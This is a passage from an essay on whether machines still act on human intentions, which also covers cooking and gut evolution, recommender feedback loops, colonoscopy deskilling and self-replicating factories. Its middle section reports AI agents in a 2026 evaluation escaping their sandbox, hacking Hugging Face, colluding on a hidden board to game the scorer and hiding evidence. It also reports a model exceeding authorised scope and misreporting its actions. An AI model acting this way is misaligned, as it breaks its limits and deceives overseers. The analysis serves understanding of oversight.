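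Ihde called a machine in the last of these relations a "quasi-other". The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek added that a quasi-other needs some independence and some interaction with people. He thought a car was much less of an other than a horse, which can be startled when a rabbit crosses its path. Ihde suspected that even a robot he met giving directions to customers in a Japanese department store was just an amusing kind of signpost.

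Kanemitsu thinks that some robots have gone further, because they change what people do in ways that people don't expect. A fuel warning light sends a driver to a petrol station, but she wants it to do that. His more interesting example is a Japanese robot shaped like a rubbish bin. It can't pick up litter, but it uses movements and sounds to get children to do it. Kanemitsu calls such a machine an "another-other".

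But the bin's designers wanted the children to help, so its influence on them still carries out a human intention. Kanemitsu also mentions the Telenoid, a small android that makes people feel that a distant acquaintance is beside them. But a person operates it remotely, which puts it at the first degree of delegation. A faceless program could pursue an aim of its own without people feeling that anyone was there. Ihde's relations describe how a machine appears to people. They may help predict which machines people will trust or grow fond of, but they can't show at what point a machine stops acting under human direction.

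Verbeek also pointed out that people don't really "use" some newer technologies. A room that reacts to whoever walks in has no user giving it orders, but its goal still comes from whoever set it up.

### Who acts when a robot acts

Some philosophers think that humans no longer exercise agency when machines choose their own actions. Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons choose targets for their own reasons, so it would be unfair to hold their programmers or commanders responsible for the deaths the weapons cause. Mark Coeckelbergh wrote that when someone uses an automated car, all agency passes to the machine.

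Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that a machine can be an agent without acting independently. He distinguishes several grades of agency. A basic agent pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings, and a principled agent also follows rules. A supervised agent does both under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and answer with reasons. Nyholm thinks an automated car, much like a small child, is a supervised agent but not a responsible one.

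Nyholm then asks who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her parents tell her to rake the leaves and watch how she does it, they and the child are acting together, even though she does most of the work. He likens the car to the child raking leaves because the passenger chose the destination, and lawmakers and engineers set the traffic rules and safety standards.

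Several people may jointly direct one machine. After a Google car hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility and promised to improve the software. After a fatal crash that May, Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised improvements. Nyholm suggests that the traveller sets the goal and the company determines the means. The claim that a machine does what "its user" wants can obscure this division.

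The American philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents, although they do carry the intentions of the people who design and use them. Critics of Nyholm similarly argue that a car can't share an aim with anyone, so its owner is responsible as the user of an instrument. The dispute matters for assigning blame, but much less for whether the machine carries out human intentions, because on both views the goal comes from people.

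Kropp and Renner say in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* that a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it. That is true of present robots, but a robot can depend on people without serving them.

More importantly, Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can stop or update. He accepts that people could lose control of a machine, and that it would then no longer make sense to call it a collaborator. Until then, it can still count as one, however much planning it does. In 2017 this exception was remote, but by 2026 there were real incidents to test it on.

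### The intrusion of July 2026

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to complete a task through a series of actions, such as running code or searching for files. In July 2026 OpenAI was using such agents to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

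OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 of the agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat. Some 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get past.

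Several experts saw the model as a badly aimed tool. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that it followed the goal it was set "in the cleverest way it could think of" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to the word "rogue" in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, because people had decided to switch off some of the safeguards. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel added that such language moves the blame from the company to its model. A figure that OpenAI later published supports these experts' view. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

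Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but argues that misalignment was always going to work that way. Misalignment means that an AI system acts in ways the people responsible for it did not intend. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible likewise follows its instructions, and turns the whole world into paperclips.

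Much of this disagreement is about what the goal was. If it was to get a high score, the agents stuck to it. But OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, and a stolen answer doesn't show that. People who give instructions leave some of what they want unstated and rely on the other party to fill it in. The family that asks for a tidy kitchen doesn't expect to have to rule out taking the neighbours' dishes. In this sense, the agents followed the wording of their instructions but not the intention behind them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company initially treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

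Some agents also drifted away from the goal itself. OpenAI reports that they stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its working notes, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a deadline. These agents don't fit neatly into either of the last two degrees of delegation, since they had neither kept to the goal that people gave them nor invented a new one. They had taken it from other machines. (Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.)

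Viewing the agents as badly aimed tools explains why they went looking for answers, but not this drift, because tools don't pick up new purposes from each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said in July that he saw no sign of an attempt to mislead users. The August investigation complicates that, because agents had tried to hide evidence of cheating, though Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

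### One failure or a lasting tendency

A single intrusion by an AI agent, however serious, can't establish that machfine actions no longer follow human intentions, just as one misunderstood instruction doesn't make a person an unreliable assistant. Establishing that would take a steady pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need to know, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances.

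The evidence so far is partial, but it suggests a tendency. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the intrusion and found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access and communicated with each other without permission. Training had rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI did not intend to teach a model to cheat, but a process that rewards successful results will also reward cheating that it fails to catch.

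Similar behaviour has appeared in other models and at other times. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8 per cent. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into Australia's public health insurance system.

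In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the problem was that the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always accurately report what it had done. It was worse on deception than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

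This difficulty arises at the third degree of delegation, where people let the machine choose the means so that it won't come back to them with every small problem. Some obstacles, like a locked door, are there on purpose. A useful agent has to distinguish these from the obstacles it should get around, which takes the kind of guesswork implied by Aristotle's word "anticipating".

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes its reasoning recognised that an action was outside the permitted scope, and it went ahead anyway. That is worse than guessing wrongly about what is allowed, because the model already had that information. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model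 may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

### Can people still set, correct and withdraw the goal?

To judge whether people still direct a machine, it is enough to check whether they can set its goal, correct that goal while the machine is working, and withdraw it altogether. This test shouldn't depend on settling what the machine really wants. If people can do all three, the machine still carries out human intentions, even if it makes serious mistakes. It has stopped doing so if they repeatedly fail at all three, even if it happens to be doing something useful.

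Setting a goal includes setting its limits. OpenAI's agents worked on the tasks they were given, but they often exceeded the limits, both in July and in AISI's simulations, which is the weakest part of the record.

There is less evidence on correction. In early July OpenAI's security team fixed an outage by rebuilding the affected system. This also wiped the agents' message board, though the team did not understand what the board was. By 8 July the agents had made another. This shows how little a repair achieves when the people making it don't know what the machines are doing. It doesn't prove the agents would have ignored a correction, because nobody had told them to stop. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois, who said OpenAI had judged the model's intent once, at the start, when it should have decided again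 whether to let the task continue each time the agent gained a new capability.

Developers can also correct a model afterwards by retraining it. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is impossible. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* raises the concern that the company is treating the symptoms and mistaking this for a change in the underlying misalignment. Observing the models in situations that the new training did not cover would test this, since a model that had only learned to avoid the specific offences of July would find other ways to cheat.

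People passed the last part of the test, though late. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' activity in May, but the company began stopping the test runs only after an alert on 19 July. It then quarantined the main model. The company responded faster to a smaller breach on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a withdrawal, but an easier one because the model had not been released to the public.

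So OpenAI lost the ability to direct these agents for at least a few days, and then regained it. The relationship survived in large part because the company could still find the model and shut it off. Nolan says that a model nobody could locate or switch off would be a different and harder problem. Astral Codex Ten reports the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. It also asks whether a model would resist being switched off if that would keep it from getting a good score, which can't be learned from switching off agents that aren't trying to prevent it.

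Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly. Such a law could ensure that systems can be shut down, but it would not settle who controls the switch. People who had lost their political influence might find that even a perfectly obedient machine obeyed someone else. The law also could not make anyone willing to use the switch. OpenAI could shelve a model that no customer yet relied on, but a hospital that had built its night shift around one would find it much harder to turn off.

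## How people came to depend on their tools

A hospital that has built its night shift around an AI system could go back to working without it, though it would need more staff and some patients might suffer. Biologists would call this dependence facultative. People's dependence on cooked food looks obligate, because the human body no longer seems able to live on raw wild food. Cooking is therefore a good example of how a useful habit can become a need.

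### Cooking and the human gut

Charles Darwin thought that the control of fire was probably the greatest human discovery apart from language. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss later proposed that cooking had no significant effect on the body, and nobody objected. Wrangham and Carmody side with Darwin and argue in *Human adaptation to the control of fire* (2010) that cooking changed human anatomy.

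Their argument begins with where digestion happens. Enzymes in the small intestine break food down for the body to absorb. Microbes in the large intestine ferment the rest and keep much of the energy. A person gets no energy from protein that travels that far, and only about half the energy from carbohydrate. Researchers overlooked this loss because hardly any raw starch or protein remains undigested in feces. They found it by studying patients with an ileostomy, a surgical opening through which food leaves the body at the end of the small intestine.

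Cooking lets the small intestine digest more of the food, which raises the energy people get from starchy foods such as oats and potatoes by 12 to 35 per cent, and from egg protein by 45 to 78 per cent. Cooked food may also take less energy to digest. Pythons spent 12 to 13 per cent less energy digesting cooked meat than raw meat, though nobody had tested this directly in mammals.

An animal that always has cooked food gains little from a large colon, and gut tissue uses a lot of energy. Individuals born with slightly smaller guts would have had more energy for growth and for children, so small guts would have become more common. The human gut is about 60 per cent of the size expected for a primate of our weight, according to the few measurements available. Human molars are small too. Cooking was only an advantage at first, but it became a necessity once the gut had shrunk too far to get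 enough out of raw food. People alive at the time may not have noticed the change.

Wrangham and Carmody know of no society that has lived on raw wild food, and of no individual who has done so for more than a few weeks. According to *Burn Selection*, all preindustrial cultures of our species could make fire or at least keep it going. Koebnick and colleagues surveyed 513 people in Germany who had eaten raw food for a long time. About half of the women whose diet was entirely raw had stopped menstruating, which can be a sign of too little energy, even though they had access to farmed food from all over the world in every season, had blenders to break it up, and exercised less than foragers do.

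A survey taken at one moment can't show that the diet was the cause, since people who are already underweight might be drawn to it. But women who ate a larger share of raw food, and had done so for longer, were more likely to have stopped menstruating, which is consistent with the diet being the cause. The word "obligate" may also need qualifying, because the other half of these women were still menstruating without a stove. They relied instead on blenders, plant breeding and global trade, so people may depend on preparing food outside the body by some means, not necessarily by cooking.

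### When fire became a habit

Nobody knows when our ancestors reached that point. Wrangham and Carmody suggest it was with *Homo erectus*, which appeared almost two million years ago. It had smaller chewing teeth and a smaller jaw than earlier members of the human family, and its barrel-shaped ribcage suggests a smaller gut. It was also a poorer climber, so it probably slept on the ground among lions and hyenas. Wrangham and Carmody find it hard to imagine how it did so without fire.

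Archaeologists have found few traces of fire from so early. *Man the Fat Hunter* accepts that *Homo erectus* used fire at a few sites, including one in Israel that is about 790,000 years old, but argues that regular use began only around 400,000 years ago.

In June 2026, researchers reported that bones from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa had burned 1.07 and 1.79 million years ago. According to MNCN-CSIC (2026), the Spanish natural history museum that announced the work, *Homo erectus* took fire from natural blazes and carried it about 30 metres into the cave. The museum's article *Scientists Discover the Oldest Evidence of Opportunistic and Recurrent Fire Use* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found evidence of cooking there.

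The other find comes from Barnham in Suffolk, where a team led by the British Museum unearthed heated clay, flint hand axes shattered by heat, and two pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) puts the site at over 400,000 years old. The earliest previous evidence of people making fire was 50,000 years old. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the people of Barnham may have understood what pyrite could do.

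A group that can use fire but not make it has to wait for lightning and may go without fire for months, during which anyone who could not live on raw food would starve. Natural selection could shrink the gut that far only if cooked food was available almost every day. Wonderwerk therefore supports Wrangham and Carmody's early date less than its age suggests, unless *Homo erectus* could keep a natural fire burning from one season to the next.

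Other researchers explain the small teeth of *Homo erectus* without assuming that it cooked. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* cites Zink and Lieberman's finding that food cut up with stone tools needs less chewing. It adds that *Homo erectus* may have eaten a lot of soft animal fat, and proposes that early fires mainly protected and preserved the meat of large animals. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* suggests pounding, fermentation and food already cooked by wildfires as other explanations. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that brains began to grow before anyone controlled fire, which counts against cooking as the cause of brain growth but has little bearing on the gut.

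A late date also has problems. Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, pointed out that it does not explain the weak jaws of early *Homo*, and that the later changes in anatomy look too small for a shift as large as cooking. He concluded that no solution was yet satisfactory.

Most of the rival explanations replace fire with another technique, such as cutting food with stone blades or fermenting it. The dispute is mainly about which technique our ancestors first used to soften their food. Whichever it was, it did outside the body some of the work that jaws and guts had done, and the body changed to match. People today still need some such technique.

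### Why milk is different

Dairying also changed human genes, but people came to depend on it much less. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, and most people, make far less of it after weaning, and an adult without it may get cramps and diarrhoea from fresh milk. Once people kept animals for milk, those with a mutation that kept them making lactase could get more food from the same herd. They left more descendants, so the mutation spread. Wrangham and Carmody note that this ability evolved at least twice in the last 7,000 years, as an example of how quickly a change in diet can alter the body.

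The herders' mutation gave adults the ability to digest milk, but those who have it can still live perfectly well on beans. So a technology can change human genes and still leave people able to give it up. The need becomes obligate when people can no longer do the job without the tool, as happened with cooking, where the body lost an ability it used to have.

Losing the means to cook would be a disaster today, partly because cooking caused the human gut to shrink. In that respect, cooking resembles the "addiction" to gut microbes that Moran and colleagues suspected in animals, although cooking did give people more energy.

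### Moving functions out of the body

Cooking fits well with a general theory of the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986), who held that human evolution moved functions from the body into tools and other things outside it. The philosopher Charles Lenay explains the theory in a chapter of *French Philosophy of Technology*, edited by Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent.

Leroi-Gourhan traced people's dependence on tools to upright posture, remarking that "it all began with the feet". An animal that walks upright has its hands free while it moves, and if it also has a short face and no fangs, it needs something else to cut and fight with. The earliest toolmakers he knew of stood much as we do but had tiny brains, which was evidence against the view that intelligence came first. He thought the brain grew afterwards, because a larger one was useful to an animal that already had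 tools to control.

The archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan compared the size of early humans' brains with the number of different stone tools they made and the length of cutting edge they got from a kilogram of flint. For most of prehistory, the tools improved about as slowly as the brain grew. He concluded that the first tools were almost part of their makers' biology, as claws are. With *Homo sapiens*, technology began to change much faster than bodies.

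Lenay attributes the acceleration to memory gradually moving out of the body. A flint blade can outlast its maker, so a child can pick it up and gain a power she did not have to invent. Later toolmakers used some tools to make others, in longer sequences of steps. Eventually people could reproduce a new technique by learning it from one another, without genetic change. Groups then came to differ in their inherited techniques and customs, much as species differ in their genes.

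The comparison with claws is the weakest part of this theory. Tools could also stay the same for hundreds of thousands of years if children copied their elders faithfully and had no reason to change anything. Wood rarely survives that long, so the evidence of many inventions may be lost. Chimpanzees also use tools to crack nuts, and their methods differ between populations. On Lenay's reading, Leroi-Gourhan could answer that chimpanzees improvise a tool when a problem comes up, while early humans grew up among existing tools and had to adapt to them.

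The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler made the stronger claim in *Technics and Time* (1994) that there was no human being before technics, his word for tools and techniques. He retold the Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives the animals their fur, speed and claws and has nothing left for people, so Prometheus has to steal fire for them. In Stiegler's view, people and tools formed each other, so people were never complete beings who later acquired tools.

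Stiegler thought Leroi-Gourhan overlooked this when he described a change in the front of the brain as a turning point for *Homo sapiens*. If the modern mind came from a sudden mutation, tools had little to do with it. To avoid this problem, Stiegler treated even the first stone tools as external memory. Lenay replies that technology would then have had its own history from the start, which is hard to reconcile with how little tools changed for so long. Lenay prefers a gradual separation, with no single moment at which humanity appeared.

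Stiegler's claim is true by definition if "human" means a creature that lives by using tools. If it is a claim about ancestry, the evidence supports it. *The discovery of fire by humans* describes sites with stone tools and butchered bones from 2.6 million years ago, well before the appearance of *Homo erectus*, which had a roughly modern body.

Even if people needed technology to come into existence, they may not always need it. Everyone needed an umbilical cord to develop in the womb, but nobody needs one for long after birth. If people still depend on tools, it is because of the guts, teeth and cities they have now.

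People also depend more on what a device does than on the device itself. Many people go for weeks without seeing a flame, because an electric oven or a factory cooks their food. If Wrangham is right, campfires helped to make us human, yet most of us have given them up. Someone who argues that people will always need AI because they have always needed technology overlooks the possibility that something else could replace AI. It is the same mistake to argue that technology will always need people because it always has.

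### A loop that runs in days

The human gut changed very slowly. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a much faster process, in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. The paper concentrates on recommenders, the programs that suggest songs, products, routes or posts. A company trains its recommender on people's choices. The recommender's suggestions then influence people's next choices, which go into the next round of training.

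Suppose a music service shows a listener ten songs a day, at first five jazz and five folk. She slightly prefers jazz, and plays 60 per cent of the jazz songs and 40 per cent of the folk songs she is shown. On the first day she plays three jazz songs and two folk songs. Overnight the service retrains its recommender on those plays, 60 per cent of which were jazz, and the next day it gives jazz six of the ten places. She then plays, on average, 3.6 jazz songs and 1.6 folk songs, so jazz now makes up 69 per cent of her plays, although her taste hasn't changed.

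If *s* is jazz's share of the screen, its share in the next round is 0.6*s* ÷ (0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*)). Each round multiplies the ratio of jazz to folk by 1.5, so after ten rounds jazz has about 98 per cent of the places. The recommender reflected what she had played at every step, yet a mild preference has left her with almost no folk music to choose from.

So far, only the recommender has changed. The process becomes co-evolution if the extra jazz also changes the listener, perhaps because she learns to hear more in it and starts to play 70 per cent of the jazz songs she sees. In a theoretical study that Pedreschi and colleagues discuss, Jiang and colleagues found that a perfectly accurate recommender narrows users' interests quickly. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. The music service could also keep two places a day for random songs, so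 that folk never disappeared.

This kind of feedback loop can mislead institutions as well as listeners. Ensign and colleagues simulated a program that sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where there are more of them, and their reports lead the program to send even more officers to the same districts. Over time, the simulated distribution of crime became unrealistic compared with historical records. They proposed a correction that makes the program less likely to send officers back to a district because of their own reports from it.

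A suggestion that works for one person can also stop working when many people follow it. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small New Jersey town, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

How strongly these loops change people is still unclear, because most studies cover only half of the loop. On Twitter, Huszár and colleagues compared users who had a personalised timeline with users who saw the newest posts first. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties benefited more than left-wing ones. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations affect what people see, but it did not track how users' reactions affected the next round of training. Researchers would need to know what the system recommended in each round, what users did, and how the company retrained it. Platforms own most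 of this data and rarely make it public. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that results often contradict each other because researchers use different data and methods.

The loop alone doesn't make the listener dependent, because she can close her account and lose only a service that fits her habits. Her children start afresh, unless families one day hand down AI systems that have learned alongside them. Leaving would be harder if she had forgotten how to find music on her own, or had never learned. So with AI, as with cooking, it matters whether people lose the ability to do without it.

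### Colonoscopists with and without AI

Researchers have measured this kind of loss in doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while she works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI software came into routine use. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

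But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may vary with the season. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they had data from only three months in each period, in one country. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. It recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

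| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start, so the trial found no lasting harm or learning.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the period when they did their unaided procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the lost skill may return after doctors stop using the software. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians kept their skill because they never relied on the software. Their results did not improve even while it was on, and some of the doctors in the trial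 found its sound signal disturbing.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. Individual results also differed from the averages, with six of the 13 doctors doing worse at the end than at the start and five doing better. In a study discussed in the trial's report, Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but doctors may improve with practice, which could mask a loss.

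Doctors who learn with the software from the start have no earlier skill to lose, but they might never develop the skill to work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the later independent work of six doctors and concluded that training with AI had improved it. This is encouraging, but six doctors is a small sample, and the researchers looked back at past work rather than randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without AI.

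A temporary loss of skill therefore seems plausible, while the case for a lasting one is weak. But colonoscopy is a mild test, because the software only points to a spot, and the doctor still steers the camera, examines the spot and decides what to do. A student who has a chatbot write her essay, or a programmer who has it write his code, skips much more of the practice, so the results from Norway are no reason to reassure either of them.

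A doctor who recovers her skill a few months after losing the software depends on it only facultatively. For practical purposes, the dependence would become obligate if hospitals stopped training people to work without the software and the last doctors who could teach them retired. This could happen within one working life, without any genetic change.

### Dependence in one direction

People can come to depend on something that does not depend on them. Fire is the clearest example, because forests burn whether or not anyone is there. Dairy cattle show the reverse. Most people could give up milk, but a cow bred to produce far more than a calf can drink would do badly without a farmer.

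Music recommenders learn from listeners' choices, but a listener's dependence on a recommender doesn't make her choices more useful to it. It can learn just as much from someone who could leave tomorrow as from someone who has forgotten how to find music for herself. Her dependence mainly helps the company, which can raise its price or show her more advertisements with less risk that she will leave.

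If a doctor loses her ability to spot adenomas without detection software, she finds it harder to refuse the software, but the software doesn't become any more reliant on her. AI systems' need for people depends on the work people do for them, such as making their chips and repairing their power lines. Machines could take over that work while people become more dependent on machines.

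## How machines depend on people to be built, powered and repaired

Every machine so far has needed people to make it. In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan called people "the sex organs of the machine world" because they help machines multiply and take new forms, as bees do for plants. He thought machines bring people wealth in return. Almost a century earlier, Butler's first writer had made much the same comparison, using the clover that needs a bumblebee to reproduce.

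McLuhan wrote later in the book that people have always had this role. He was right about the past, but plants can stop needing bees. Grasses release their pollen into the wind, and many wind-pollinated plants descend from ancestors that relied on insects. Machines could stop needing people only if they could build other machines as complicated as themselves and supply the materials, power and repairs.

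### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A car factory is far more complicated than a car, and no number of cars could build a car factory. Examples like this suggest that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Animals and plants, however, can produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations their descendants can become more complicated. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann was looking for the level of complexity above which a machine could do the same.

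He also had to deal with a logical objection. To copy itself, a machine seems to need a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains the solution John von Neumann had reached by 1948. His machine has a building unit, which reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever the tape describes, a copying unit, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit, which runs the other two. When the tape describes these three units, the building unit makes a second machine and the copying unit makes a second tape. The new machine gets the new tape, making it a complete copy of the original. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it directly.

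The tape can also describe M together with an extra tool. The offspring then has the tool, and so do its offspring, because they inherit the tape. Random errors in the tape can be inherited too, so these machines could in principle evolve. Living cells turned out to work similarly. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and copies the DNA when it divides.

In von Neumann's simplest picture, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right ones together. He saw that the difficulty of the task depends on what counts as a part. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study report, gives the trivial example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished.

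Von Neumann worked out only one version of his self-reproducing machine in detail, on a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. The machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995, nearly four decades after his death. His work answered the logical objection, but it left out fuel, energy and repair. He also assumed a sea of ready-made parts, whereas real machines depend on mines, refineries and other factories.

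### NASA's factory on the Moon

NASA studied machines that could make more machines like themselves because launching heavy equipment is expensive. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1979 working group that imagined landing 100 tons of machinery on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells. The job would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery like itself. That year NASA's head, Robert Frosch, said publicly that engineers could develop such a system "in a decade or so".

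In 1980 a team at a NASA study designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. The first factory would spend a year unpacking, and the number of factories would then double every year, reaching 1,024 after 11 years.

That works only if the factory can make everything it consists of. Closure is the share of a machine system's inputs that the system can make without outside help. Freitas and Gilbreath's report distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that smelts its own metal and generates its own power, but needs people on Earth to tell it what to do next, has no closure of information.

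To make its own ball bearings, a factory needs a machine that may contain other parts the factory can't make. The team reasoned that the list of parts never ends if each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, and ends if each requires fewer than one. For illustration, suppose the factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, each kind requires *r* new kinds, and each of those requires *r* more. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …), or 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*). The factory needs 2,000 kinds of part when *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *r* is 0.9.

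Two NASA-linked engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued that the list of parts a self-sufficient machine economy needs must be finite, because taking apart every existing machine would leave a finite pile of parts. That is true, but the pile could be as large as world industry, which already makes all its own machines with people working throughout it. The report acknowledges that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

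Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible for particular products. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. The team suggested that importing them from Earth might be cheaper than making them on the Moon.

The team's calculations show how much more soil the factory may have to process to reach the last few per cent of closure. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the factory but only 0.1 per cent of lunar soil, the factory has to process nearly 11 kilograms of soil for each kilogram it builds, allowing for 7 per cent losses. On each of the three lists of elements the team tried, the factory could reach more than 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Complete closure took 45 kilograms if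 the factory contained 18 elements, 1,631 if it contained 28, and 2,984 if it contained the 84 that American industry used. Machines can therefore become independent much more easily if their design avoids rare materials.

These percentages are shares of mass, so they understate the remaining dependence. A robot's chips weigh almost nothing, but the robot can't work without them. "Vitamin" is a good name for such parts, since people need only milligrams of vitamin C a day but get scurvy without it.

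Where full automation would not be economical, the report proposed making people permanent "symbionts" of the factory. They would work on site or by remote control, supplying what the factory could not provide for itself.

NASA never funded the project, and Frosch left in 1981, so his forecast did not get a fair test. Freitas and Merkle describe the steps the team had planned. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made modules, such as circuit boards and arm joints, then from single chips, motors and gears. Finally, it would build the machines that make those parts. These steps are still a good way to judge an announcement that robots are now building robots. Robot arms that bolt together new arms from joints delivered by a supplier have taken only the easiest step.

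### Copying a program and building a chip

An AI model is a set of files, so it is easy to copy. In von Neumann's terms, software has a unit that copies instructions but none that builds the machine to run them. Each running copy needs chips and electricity, which people provide in data centres.

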